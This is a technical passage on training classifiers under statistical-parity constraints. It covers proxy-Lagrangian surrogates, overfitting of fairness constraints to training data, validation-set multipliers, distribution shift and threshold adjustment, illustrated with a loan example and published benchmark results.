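The proxy-Lagrangian multiplier depends on counted decisions rather than the surrogate's value. This helped on CelebA, where the linear model trained with the method of Cotter and colleagues had a true gap of 0.05 even though the groups' average scores differed by 0.43. Across all six data sets and both kinds of model, the method's average parity gap never exceeded 0.06, while the covariance constraint's reached 0.45.

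The surrogate still determines the direction in which the model moves, and a poor direction reduces accuracy. For example, suppose group B has two equally common types of applicant. The first type scores −0.1, and shifting its score by $s$ adds $s^2$ to the loss. The second scores −0.9, and the same shift adds only $0.25s^2$. Between −1 and 1 the hinge has the same slope for everyone, so the multiplier that moves the first type by 0.1, just enough for approval, moves the second by 0.4, to −0.5. The second type is still rejected, so moving it adds 0.04 to the loss without any extra approvals, on top of the 0.01 needed to approve the first type.

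The true constraint measures only whether the rates are equal, so it does not detect this waste. In the tests by Lohaus and colleagues, the method's error on Adult was 24%, no better than that of a classifier that gives everyone the same answer. On Communities and Crime it was 32%, against 34% for such a classifier. The Bank Marketing run that collapsed to a constant used the hinge for both players, but these results suggest that counting real decisions does not rule out a similar outcome. The hinge may not be the only cause, since SearchFair and the covariance constraint also ended at a constant on Adult with a linear model, and none of the models had the protected attribute as an input.

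With a linear proxy, updating the multiplier from counted decisions would make things worse. As the runaway example shows, the model can keep reducing the surrogate without changing any decision, so the true violation would persist and the multiplier would keep growing past its critical value. The hinge avoids this because it is never negative. A very sharp sigmoid has the opposite weakness because its gradient is practically zero when a whole group scores far below the threshold, so increasing the multiplier has almost no effect.

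Bendekgey and Sudderth point out that methods for setting multipliers, including that of Cotter and colleagues, need a surrogate but offer no guidance on choosing one. If a plain sigmoid replaces the hinge, the proxy-Lagrangian theorem's comparison of training losses no longer applies, because the sigmoid is not an upper bound on the count. Doubling the sigmoid gives an upper bound, but the doubled values for approval and refusal add to 2 for every score, and the constraints on two groups conflict just as the hinge constraints do. The bound on parity violations holds for both sigmoids, because its proof uses only the counted decisions.

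## Whether parity reached in training holds on new data

A constraint on counted decisions covers only the people in the training set, but a bank that trains a classifier on last year's applicants wants parity among next year's. The original experiments on the Business Entity Resolution and Adult datasets showed larger violations on test data than in training.

### Why a constraint can fail on new people

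Suppose next year's applicants come from the same population as the 1,000 in the loan example. Group B has 400 members in the training set, so even for a classifier fixed in advance, the group's approval rate in that sample has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. For such a classifier, the error averages zero across samples. But training selects the model with the lowest loss among those that satisfy the constraint in the sample, which favours models whose sample gap is, by chance, smaller than their true gap. A model exactly at the limit in training therefore tends to exceed it on new data.

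Flexible models can overfit the parity constraint much more than simple ones. To meet a slack of 0.02 with 450 loans, the bank has to move 22 approvals from group A to group B. A linear model with group membership as an input can do this by adding a constant to group B's scores, and that rule also applies to new applicants. A large network can instead memorise 22 people in each group and reverse their decisions. The gap to the overall rate is then 2 points among the 1,000 training applicants but still about 7.5 among new ones. The multiplier does not correct this because it is updated using decisions for the same 1,000 people, which meet the constraint.

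Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, bound the expected difference between the parity gap on new data and the gap in training. For $n$ training examples in two groups of fixed sizes $n_0$ and $n_1$, one version of the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0+2}+\frac{1}{n_1+2}\right)^2 I}$$

$I$ is the mutual information between the finished model and the training people's features and group memberships. It measures how much the model reveals about the people it was trained on. Labels do not appear in the bound because parity does not use them. If $I$ is 1 nat (about 1.4 bits), the bound is 9 points for groups of 600 and 400, and 24 points for groups of 900 and 100. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 2 points for the groups of 600 and 400 would require $I$ to be below 0.05, but it is far higher for a network that has memorised dozens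 of applicants. The bound shows why group size and memorisation matter, but it is too loose to certify a large network. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) similarly finds that the gap measured in training is reliable if the model adapts only weakly to the sample and no group is vanishingly small.

### A separate data set for the multipliers

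Developers usually choose settings such as the learning rate on data that the model did not train on. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, choose the multipliers in the same way. The model player minimises the loss and proxies, weighted by the multipliers, on a training set. The multiplier player updates the multipliers using the true violations it counts on a validation set. If the network memorises 22 training applicants, the validation gap does not change, so the multiplier on the constraint keeps rising.

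The validation set influences the model only through $m+1$ weights, one for the loss and one for each of the $m$ constraints. To turn this into a proof, Cotter and colleagues round the weights to a finite grid and assume an oracle that nearly minimises the training objective and always returns the same model for the same weights. The list of models that training can produce is then fixed before anyone looks at the validation set, and a standard bound for a finite list applies. With probability $1-\delta$, every true constraint value on the validation set is within

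$$B\sqrt{\frac{m\ln(10\tilde B/\epsilon)+\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{val}}}}$$

of its population value. $B$ is the range of one example's contribution to a constraint, $\tilde B$ is the largest size of any single loss or proxy value, $\epsilon$ is the optimisation tolerance, and $n_{\text{val}}$ is the size of the validation set. The number of parameters in the model does not appear, whereas the corresponding bound for a single data set grows with the complexity of the model.

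The guarantee still needs a lot of data. For a parity constraint against the overall rate, $B$ is one divided by the group's share, so it is 2.5 for group B. With two constraints, $\tilde B = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, keeping the error to at most 2 points with 95% probability takes about 180,000 validation cases. The guarantee also has both weaknesses of the original theorem, because it needs a high average weight on the loss and compares losses only with those of models that satisfy the proxies.

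Another version replaces the oracle with gradient descent but requires strongly convex losses, which excludes neural networks. In their experiments, Cotter and colleagues updated both players at once with noisy gradient steps. The counting argument does not apply to this procedure, because each model depends on the full history of the weights, not just their current values.

They first tested the idea on artificial data that are easy to overfit, constraining recall to be at least 97%. Using two data sets brought the test violation closer to zero but slightly reduced accuracy, and it helped most for the largest network, with 100 hidden units. They then tested the idea on four real data sets. Each cell below gives the test error followed by the largest test violation, averaged over 100 runs.

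| Data set and constraint | Unconstrained | One data set | Two data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, parity under the 80% rule | 0.156, 0.075 | 0.156, 0.011 | 0.169, 0.005 |
| COMPAS, equal opportunity | 0.353, 0.046 | 0.353, 0.038 | 0.378, 0.004 |
| Communities and Crime, false positive rates | 0.142, 0.300 | 0.173, 0.022 | 0.199, −0.008 |
| Business Entity Resolution, recall and accuracy | 0.156, 0.278 | 0.222, 0.073 | 0.221, 0.072 |

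The Adult row is the most relevant because it combines statistical parity with a neural network, which has 50 hidden units. Ordinary constrained training reduced the violation from 7.5 points to 1.1. Using a validation set halved the remaining violation but raised the error by 1.3 points. The validation set made no difference on Business Entity Resolution. Neither version satisfied the constraints there even on its own data, with violations of 2.6 and 4.0 points, so optimisation was much of the problem.

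The extra error comes from the smaller training set. Cotter and colleagues split the data in half, so the Adult network trained on about 16,000 people, while the single-set version used all 32,561. The network trained on half the data fitted its training set more closely, with an error of 11.0% against 13.2%, but did worse on new people. A developer could instead reduce the slack by a point and train on all the data, but Cotter and colleagues did not test this.

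### Large image networks

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, tested fairness objectives on much bigger models. For medical images they used a 121-layer network that detects five conditions in chest X-rays, with 223,413 images split into training and validation sets and a separate test set. They added one of four objectives:

- an equal-loss penalty on the difference between men's and women's average loss
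- a penalty for equalised odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates
- a disparate-impact penalty on the ratio of the groups' average predicted probabilities, the closest of the four to parity
- min-max training, which lowers the loss of whichever group is currently worse off

Fairness was measured by AUC, the probability that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one. The table shows the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions.

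| Objective | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Disparate impact | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Min-max | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.049 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that large networks overfit fairness objectives, since the gaps are tiny in training and two of the penalties nearly double the test gap between men and women. The equal-loss penalty reduced that gap but widened the gaps between age groups. However, the test set has only 234 images, so AUC differences of a few hundredths between men and women could easily be noise. On the validation set, which has over 40,000 images from the same source as the training data, no objective changed the gap by more than 0.004. These results show that the penalties did little good, but they are weaker evidence that the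 penalties did harm. They also don't measure parity directly, because two groups can have equal AUC and very different positive-prediction rates.

The face recognition results are more convincing. Networks trained on photographs of 9,177 celebrities recognised men better than women, and Cherepanova and colleagues tried to compensate by requiring a wider separation between women's faces during training. The network learned to separate those particular women better, so the accuracy gap on new photographs of the same celebrities fell from 6.3 points to 1.4. On 1,000 people the network had never seen, the gap rose from 4.2 points to 8.1, because accuracy for women dropped from 90.7% to 85.7%.

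They also applied the penalties to held-out data, and the test gaps on X-rays grew in that case too. This result does not count against the two-dataset method of Cotter and colleagues, because the penalty's gradient changed the network's parameters, so millions of them could fit the held-out set. In the two-dataset method, the held-out set affects only a handful of weights.

### What a perfect fit does to each criterion

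One cause of the overfitting in these experiments does not apply to parity. A network that labels every training example correctly has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group. It therefore satisfies equalised odds on the training data, leaving no violation to penalise.

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs, with a penalty on the difference between men's and women's false negative rates. In a network too narrow to memorise the data, the penalty cut the test gap from 49 points to 37. In the widest network, it cut the gap only from 42.5 to 41.6. The training gap of such wide networks fell to zero after about 20,000 steps, once they had fitted the labels. Stopping training early, or reversing the gradient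 whenever the loss fell below a set level, kept the penalty active and helped. Veldanda and colleagues note that the problem does not extend to demographic parity.

A parity constraint stays active because a perfect fit reproduces the gap in the labels. In the CelebA training set, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond. A network that memorises every label satisfies equalised odds exactly but has a parity gap of 22 points. Reducing the gap to 2 points requires a network of any size to mislabel at least 13,800 training photographs, or 8.5% of the total.

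The unconstrained networks in the two-dataset experiments show the same contrast. On Adult, where the constraint was parity, the violation was 7.7 points on the training data and 7.5 on the test data, although the error rose from 10.2% in training to 15.6% in testing. On COMPAS, where the constraint was equal opportunity, the violation was only 0.4 points on the training data but 4.6 on the test data. A developer can thus see a parity problem in the training data even when the model overfits.

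A classifier that satisfies the parity constraint on its training data can still violate it on new data. To reach parity, the network has to misclassify thousands of training examples, and a flexible network can memorise which ones.

### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023), Mao, Deng and colleagues responded to Cherepanova and colleagues by letting fairness training change only the last layer of the network. They train an 18-layer network normally, then retrain its last layer with a fairness penalty, on a small set with equal numbers of blond men, blond women, other men and other women. The last layer has about 1,000 of the network's 11 million parameters, so it cannot memorise much.

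The table shows the equalised-odds gap on CelebA, averaged over 20 runs. This gap is the larger of two differences between the groups, one in true positive rate and the other in false positive rate.

| Method | Training gap | Test gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the whole network | 0.000 | 0.499 | 0.914 |
| Last layer, no balancing or penalty | 0.308 | 0.327 | 0.913 |
| Last layer, balanced data only | 0.100 | 0.207 | 0.908 |
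| Last layer, penalty only | 0.177 | 0.153 | 0.901 |
| Last layer, balanced data and penalty | 0.031 | 0.107 | 0.892 |

The full method reduced the test gap by almost 40 points and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. On another set of face photographs, it reduced the gap from 0.141 to 0.026. The small number of parameters may not fully explain the improvement, because retraining any other block of layers except the first also worked.

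Mao and colleagues left out statistical parity on the grounds that it cannot distinguish qualified people from others. Their method would need a change before a developer could use it for parity, because balancing the data hides the disparity. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of blond people and wrongly flags 10% of the others, whatever their sex. On the balanced set, where half of each sex is blond, it labels half of the men and half of the women blond, so its parity gap is zero. With CelebA's real proportions, it labels 29% of the women and 12% of the men blond. The developer has to keep each group's true base rate in the retraining set or reweight the set to match those rates.

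### Direct tests of parity

Laakom and colleagues tested parity by training networks on between 250 and 2,500 people from the COMPAS dataset, without a fairness term and with three parity penalties. In every case the parity gap was larger on new data than on the training data, and this increase was largest for the smallest training sets. Compared with training without a fairness term, some penalties made the increase slightly smaller, and others doubled it in some cases.

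They then drew half of each mini-batch from each group. With a direct penalty on the gap between men and women, this lowered the test gap from 0.056 to 0.042 with 250 training examples, and from 0.026 to 0.003 with 2,500. With another penalty, it lowered the gap only from 0.136 to 0.126 with 2,500 examples. The improvement was greatest with the most data, where overfitting is mildest, so balanced batches may have worked mainly by making the estimated gap less noisy during training.

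These figures probably describe average scores, not positive-prediction rates. COMPAS has only about 6,000 people, so even a classifier with exact parity that labels 45% of them positive would show a measured gap of about 0.01 by chance. A gap of 0.003 in positive-prediction rates is therefore hard to explain unless nearly everyone gets the same label. This evidence does not include a test of a parity constraint on positive-prediction rates with a large network and a large test set.

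### When the population changes

So far, the new data came from the same population as the training data. In practice the population changes, and a small change can break parity. In *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020) took a classifier with a parity gap of at most 0.02 on COMPAS and gave some people more weight and others less. The distribution of each individual feature barely changed, but the gap rose to at least 0.2.

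In the loan example, a small reweighting is enough to break parity. Suppose the bank approves 45% of both groups. If approved people become 10% more common in group A and 10% less common in group B, while the groups keep their sizes, the approval rates become 49.5% and 40.5%, a gap of 9 points.

Mandal and colleagues train against such changes by adding an adversary to the Lagrangian game. In each round, the adversary solves a set of linear programmes to find the reweighting with the largest parity gap, and the model player responds to a constraint on that reweighting. Their theorem guarantees a gap of at most $2\varepsilon$ under every possible reweighting, after a number of rounds proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$. But one possible reweighting puts all the weight on one approved person in group A and one refused person in group B, so only a classifier that gives everybody nearly the same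 chance of approval can meet this condition.

The experiments used logistic regression on four data sets of about 2,000 examples each, with five rounds for the parity game and limited reweightings at test time. On most of the data sets, the robust classifier's parity gap grew more slowly than the other classifiers' as the changes in the distribution got larger. It lost up to 5 to 10 points of accuracy on the original distribution.

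Some changes in the data break statistical parity but leave equalised odds intact. Suppose a classifier approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups, and half of each group would repay. It approves 50% of each group. If a recession lowers the share of group B who would repay to 40%, the same classifier approves 44% of group B, and a gap of 6 points opens. Equalised odds still holds exactly. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves this in general for changes that alter only how common each outcome is within a group. A perfect fit to the training data can make equalised odds look better than it is, but under this kind of change it is more durable than parity.

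If only the sizes of the groups change, each group keeps its approval rate and the gap between groups stays the same, but each group's gap to the overall rate changes. With a slack of 0.02, each group's rate can differ from the overall rate by at most 2 percentage points. If group A makes up 60% of applicants and group B the rest, B's rate can then be up to 3.3 points below A's. If A's share rises to 90%, the same 3.3-point gap puts B 3 points below the overall rate, which violates the constraint. A developer who expects the mix to change therefore has a reason to compare groups directly, although that formulation has drawbacks in training. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) defines fairness as stability under changes in group membership, so that its guarantees hold for any mix of groups at deployment.

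### Checking parity without labels

Parity needs no labels, so the bank can measure it on any sample of applicants whose group it knows. For a fixed model, the precision depends on the sample size, not the network size. If approval rates are around 45%, estimating the gap to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 4,750 people from each group, and about 19,000 for 1 point. The sample must be new, because if the bank also uses it to choose among many models, the chosen model's gap will look smaller than it is.

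The two-dataset method also needs fewer labels for parity than for other criteria, because the validation half can be unlabelled. A developer could train on every labelled case and use decisions on recent unlabelled applications to update the multipliers. Cotter and colleagues' experiments did not try this, but similar methods fit the parity step to unlabelled data. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (2025) trains the classifier on 40% of the data, fits the parity correction to another 40% without labels, and tests on the rest. The classifier estimates each person's group from the other features, so the unlabelled cases do not need a recorded group either. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) proves that, for models that predict a number, the violation after such a correction depends only on the unlabelled sample, however poor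 the original model was. The violation shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

Unlabelled data can also help during training. *Leveraging Semi-Supervised Learning for Fairness using Neural Networks* (2019) reports that adding unlabelled data improved accuracy and the parity loss on the Adult dataset. *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* (2020) reports similar benefits but assumes that labelled and unlabelled data come from similar distributions. This assumption often fails in lending, because refused applicants have no labels.

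The data used to fit a parity correction matter as much as the method. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) adjusted decision thresholds for parity in eight domains. On a healthcare data set, the adjustment cut the parity gap by more than 80% for two models but raised it from 0.089 to 0.253 for a random forest. The study attributes this increase to the data used to fit the thresholds. On two other data sets, groups with fewer than 30 test records determined the results.

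The same overfitting can occur when group membership is known for fewer examples than labels are. *FRAPPE* (2023) trained a network on the Adult dataset with a penalty on the gap in false positive rates. Group membership was known for only 0.1% of the training data, a few dozen people. The gap among them soon vanished, while the gap on the test set kept growing.

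## Accuracy lost and disparity left in comparative studies

A comparative study runs several methods on the same data and reports each method's error and parity gap on new cases. Some of that error is unavoidable, because any classifier that satisfies parity must make mistakes when the groups' base rates differ.

### The least error that parity allows

Let $b_A$ and $b_B$ be the groups' base rates, $p_A$ and $p_B$ their positive-prediction rates, and $e_A$ and $e_B$ their error rates. Within a group, the positive-prediction rate can differ from the base rate only through mistakes, so $|p_A - b_A| \le e_A$, and the same holds for group B. The distance between the two base rates is therefore limited:

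$$|b_A - b_B| \le |b_A - p_A| + |p_A - p_B| + |p_B - b_B| \le e_A + |p_A - p_B| + e_B$$

Under exact parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a lower bound of this kind on the groups' joint error, and *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that at least one group must therefore have an error rate of at least half that difference.

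In a sample of census data from Oklahoma, 30.8% of white people and 20.7% of non-white people earned more than $50,000. If a classifier predicts this outcome with exact statistical parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 0.101, so at least one group has an error rate of 5% or more. If the developer tolerates a gap of 2 percentage points between the groups' rates of positive predictions, the minimum sum falls to 0.081.

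The minimum overall error is the difference in base rates multiplied by the smaller group's share. In the loan example, this is 12.5% × 0.4, or 5%. A perfect classifier reaches it by also approving 50 people in group B who will default. If it must keep the total at 450 loans, as in the earlier calculation, it makes 60 mistakes instead.

Real classifiers make many more errors than this, so the bound is a poor guide to how much accuracy they lose. The loss depends on the model's confidence in the decisions that parity changes. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) expresses the accuracy lost by tightening parity as a sum over the people whose decisions change, where someone with a probability $\eta$ of being positive contributes $|2\eta - 1|$. Suppose the bank reverses 60 decisions. If it knew for certain who would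 repay, it would make 60 more mistakes. If the people it now refuses had a 55% chance of repaying and the people it now approves had a 45% chance, it would make only 6 more on average. The measured loss therefore tends to be small on data sets where the outcome is hard to predict.

### An income benchmark for constrained networks

Kliachkin and colleagues tested the three algorithms for noisy constraints described earlier, along with a plain augmented Lagrangian, on the Oklahoma data. Their network had two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units, and did not take race as an input. They trained it on 14,333 people and tested it on 1,792. The constraint required the average losses of white and non-white people to differ by at most 0.005. They ran each method ten times and also trained an unconstrained network and one with a fixed penalty on the difference in accuracy between the groups.

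| Method | Test parity score | Parity gap implied by the formula | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.098 | 0.196 | 0.209 |
| Fixed penalty | 0.091 | 0.182 | 0.211 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.103 | 0.206 | 0.212 |
| SSL-ALM | 0.083 | 0.166 | 0.223 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.086 | 0.172 | 0.239 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.058 | 0.116 | 0.244 |

The published formula defines the parity score as the average distance of the groups' positive-prediction rates from their mean. For two groups this is half the parity gap, so a score of 0.098 means a gap of 19.6 percentage points. That is almost twice the difference in base rates, which is possible but surprising, and the code may have reported the whole gap instead. The relative reductions are the same either way.

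The augmented Lagrangian cut the gap by 41% and raised the error by 3.5 percentage points. SSL-ALM, which adds smoothing, cut the gap by 15% and raised the error by 1.4 percentage points. A model that predicts a low income for everyone would have perfect parity and an error equal to the share of high earners. If most of the sample is white, that share is at least 25.8%, which is not much higher than the augmented Lagrangian's error of 24.4%.

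The ranking of the two methods is also unreliable. On the training data, the augmented Lagrangian's parity score was 0.083 and SSL-ALM's was 0.074, so the augmented Lagrangian had an advantage only on the test set. If a quarter of the 1,792 test cases are non-white and the model labels a fifth of each group positive, sampling alone gives the measured gap a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Averaging ten runs does not reduce this error if they share a test set.

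None of these methods constrained positive-prediction rates, so the remaining disparity is not evidence that the optimisers failed. A model can have the same average loss in both groups and still label 31% of one group and 21% of the other as positive. Kliachkin and colleagues refer readers to Cotter and colleagues for constraints on rates.

Soft and hard measures can diverge widely, as they did for the switching subgradient method. Kliachkin and colleagues also measured the Wasserstein distance between the groups' predictions, which is the average distance the predictions would have to move to make the two distributions identical. On the training data this distance was 0.001 for the switching subgradient method, against 0.062 for the unconstrained network, so the two groups had nearly the same distribution of scores. The method would rank first by this measure, yet its parity score was 0.096,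 no better than the 0.095 obtained without constraints. Its predictions clustered in the middle of the range, where a tiny difference in score can put people on opposite sides of the threshold.

A second experiment used income data from Virginia, with five groups defined by marital status and a limit of 0.05 on how far each group's loss could be from the average. The unconstrained network exceeded the limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. The three constrained algorithms stayed within the limit for all groups. A network with a fixed penalty met the limit in training but eventually exceeded it for divorced people on the test set.

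### Penalties against constraints

A fixed penalty can look good or bad depending on its weight. In the Oklahoma experiment, Kliachkin and colleagues tried several weights and measured the loss and constraint violation on validation data, averaging over five runs.

| Penalty weight | Validation loss | Constraint violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.406 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.406 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.421 | 0.012 |
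| 3 | 0.539 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.676 | 0.001 |

With a penalty weight of 4, the network learned almost nothing, as its loss stayed near the pre-training value of about 0.7. The weight of 3 was chosen so that the penalised network would satisfy the constraint, but it gave a much higher loss than SSL-ALM's 0.447. A weight of 1 would have halved the violation without raising the loss. At that weight, the violation is 0.010, slightly above SSL-ALM's 0.007, but the loss is lower. The comparison therefore favours the constrained method if the limit is strict and is close to a tie otherwise.

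The constrained algorithms differ in how much tuning they need. Across twelve settings of SSL-ALM and the augmented Lagrangian, the validation loss ranged only from 0.422 to 0.456. For the switching subgradient method it ranged from 0.409 to 0.681, and every setting that fully satisfied the constraint had a loss of at least 0.626. Stochastic Ghost had the most parameters to set, and its runs were noisy even at the better settings.

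Ramirez and colleagues compared penalties and multipliers more directly in the task described earlier, where a linear model must give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. The table shows the penalty weights that came closest to this target and the multiplier runs that reached it.

| Method | Average probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% |
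| Penalty weight 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| Penalty weight 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.3% |
| Multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes | 70.0% | 84.3% |

The multiplier settled at 1.83, between the two penalty weights whose results fell on either side of the target. A penalty of 1.83 would probably have worked too, but the researcher would have had to find it. If the average probability rises roughly in a straight line between 1.83 and 2.15, only weights between about 1.77 and 1.89 bring it within a point of the target. By contrast, the step size can vary by a factor of more than 40,000.

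This experiment also shows the difference between soft and hard measures. The model with an average probability of 70% misclassifies 63 of the 400 points. Since each class has 200 points, the model can put at most 263 points, or 65.8%, in the favoured class. A developer who wanted 70% of the decisions to go to that class would miss the target by at least four percentage points, even though the constraint on the average probability holds exactly.

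Tuning also affects total training time. In a separate experiment, Ramirez and colleagues required a small image network to use at most half of its weights, and needed seven training runs to find a suitable penalty. Constrained training took 5% longer per run than penalised training on the 70% task and 2% longer on the image network, so a single successful constrained run takes much less time than a search for a penalty. Earlier work they cite met such a target in one run.

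They limit their argument to requirements that are not negotiable. They consider a penalty more natural if a developer only wants to discourage disparity, and they accept that moderate tuning often gives adequate results. They also concede that constrained training can oscillate or diverge on non-convex problems, that the damping used to prevent this adds its own settings, and that a constraint met in training may fail on new data. The 70% task tests none of these difficulties, because the model is linear and each step uses all 400 points.

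Large numbers of constraints do not seem to slow training much. On a fairness benchmark with between 90 and 9,900 constraints, Bosák and colleagues found that the time per epoch was largely independent of the number of constraints and at most 1.3 times that of ordinary training with a penalty. Comparing every pair of 100 groups in both directions requires 9,900 constraints. They object that Cotter and colleagues' mixture of up to $m+1$ models for $m$ constraints becomes impractical at that scale, since it could contain 9,901 models. The method of Bosák and colleagues returns a single network, and in their fairness and physics experiments it matched or outperformed SSL-ALM.

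### Adjusting thresholds after training

The simplest competitor to constrained training is to train an ordinary model and then choose a different decision threshold for each group. If the model's probabilities are accurate and the developer may use group membership, this is the best possible way to meet a parity limit. Sakata and Fukuchi give the form of the optimal rule. For groups with population shares $q_A$ and $q_B$, it approves people whose probability exceeds

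$$\frac12 + \frac{t}{2q_A} \ \text{ in group A} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac12 - \frac{t}{2q_B}\ \text{ in group B}$$

The number $t$ is the one with the smallest absolute value that brings the gap within the limit, and a binary search finds it quickly. In the loan example, $t = 0.06$ gives thresholds of 55% and 42.5%, the same thresholds that the cost formula of Agarwal and colleagues produced for a multiplier of 0.1. Constrained training and threshold adjustment thus have the same target classifier when the model is unrestricted.

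Constrained training can do better when these conditions fail. For example, a lender barred from using an applicant's group in its decisions cannot apply a separate threshold to each group. A model that is too simple, or badly trained for one group, may also produce scores that no choice of thresholds can correct.

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) compared threshold adjustment with other fairness methods in more than 10,000 training and evaluation runs, on five prediction tasks using US census data with two or four groups. Adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate unconstrained model matched or beat, on both accuracy and fairness, every other method the study could feasibly test. That model used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The fairness criterion was equal error rates, so the result is only indirect evidence about statistical parity.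 The study also covered only tabular data.

The study also shows how a difference between base models can be mistaken for a difference between fairness methods. Suppose a constrained network has an error of 22%, and a gradient-boosted model with adjusted thresholds has an error of 20% at the same level of fairness. The two-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the constraint, because the base models also differ in how well they predict. To separate the two effects, the study uses unprocessing, which chooses the group thresholds that minimise the constrained network's error, ignoring fairness. If the error falls to 21.5%, the constraint accounts for half a point, and the other 1.5 points of the gap come from the network being a weaker predictor.

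### When threshold adjustment widens the gap

Threshold adjustment can also widen the gap in practice. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, the study of eight domains mentioned earlier, used Fairlearn's widely used ThresholdOptimizer. Among 14 combinations of model and domain with a gap above 20 points, the adjustment narrowed the gap in nine and widened it in five. Among four with a gap below 5 points, it widened the gap in three. In agricultural lending, where the groups were types of business, it raised one model's gap from 0.9 points to 3.1.

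Most of the large failures arose because the study measured the gap as the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. The COMPAS test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The rate for a group of one is always 0% or 100%, so the gap depends largely on that one prediction. The published gaps for COMPAS include 0.571, 0.714 and 0.857, which are four, five and six sevenths. When the study left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, which removed only 8 of the 1,235 people, the adjustment narrowed the gap for all three models. For gradient boosting, the gap fell from 0.361 to 0.200.

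The remaining large failure was a random forest that predicted student results. The tool's documented examples choose thresholds on the training data, but a random forest fits those data almost perfectly, so its training scores are a poor guide to its scores on new people. Choosing thresholds this way raised the gap from 0.235 to 0.363, while choosing them on held-out data reduced it to 0.007.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. On law school data, the adjustment cut the gap by 96% or 97% for all three models, while accuracy fell by 1 point for the random forest, 14.8 points for logistic regression and 15.9 points for gradient boosting. However, the original models used the default threshold, while the tool was set to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases. Part of the loss therefore comes from the change of objective rather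 than from parity. The study did not test an unconstrained model with thresholds chosen for balanced accuracy, which would have separated the two effects.

In consumer lending, a gradient-boosting model predicted default 2.78 times as often for the lowest income quartile as for the highest. The parity adjustment brought the ratio to 0.97, but it raised the predicted default rate from under 4% to about 40% in every quartile, when the true rate was 20%. A bank that refused loans to people predicted to default would then refuse far more people in every quartile, yet the adjustment would look successful if only the ratio were reported.

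The threshold-adjustment tool sometimes randomises between two thresholds to meet the constraint exactly. In the study, two identical runs therefore gave different results until the random seed for predictions was set separately. A developer who chooses threshold adjustment to avoid the proxy-Lagrangian method's randomised classifier may still get a randomised one.

### A parity budget for networks

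Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested a parity constraint on a neural network. They trained a logistic regression model and a network with 64 hidden units on the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute but not as an input. They used adversarial training, in which an algorithm slightly altered numerical inputs, such as age and hours worked, to increase the model's loss, and the model learned from the altered examples.

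The constraint keeps the squared difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities at or below $\tau$, so with $\tau = 0.015$ the averages can differ by up to $\sqrt{\tau}$, or 12.2 percentage points. Training updates the multiplier once per epoch using the whole training set, which avoids most of the mini-batch noise in the multiplier. The model's own updates still estimate the squared gap from batches of 32. This estimate is biased upwards, so training may penalise the gap more than the constraint requires.

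The table shows averages over three runs on unaltered test data. The last column is the share of high-earning men whom the model identifies as high earners minus the same share for high-earning women, in percentage points.

| Model | Training | Balanced accuracy | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Adversarial only | 74.0% | 18.5 | +17.3 |
| Logistic | With budget of 0.015 | 69.1% | 9.1 | −3.0 |
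| Network | Adversarial only | 77.5% | 18.3 | +8.7 |
| Network | With budget of 0.015 | 74.3% | 10.0 | −8.7 |

The budget halved the parity gap of both models. The network lost 3.2 points of balanced accuracy and the logistic model lost 4.9. A more flexible model may therefore lose less accuracy under a parity constraint, although three runs on one data set are weak evidence.

The budget is a poor predictor of the gap in actual decisions. Rivas and Frank tested budgets from 0.005 to 0.025 on inputs altered by their strongest attack. The tightest budget allows a gap of 7.1 points in average probability, but the gap in actual decisions was 2.9 points for the network and 0.25 points for the logistic model. The logistic model achieved this near-perfect parity with a balanced accuracy of 59%, compared with 50% for a model that gives everyone the same answer. Rivas and Frank state that their constraint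 does not formally limit the gap in actual decisions, and they report that gap for every budget.

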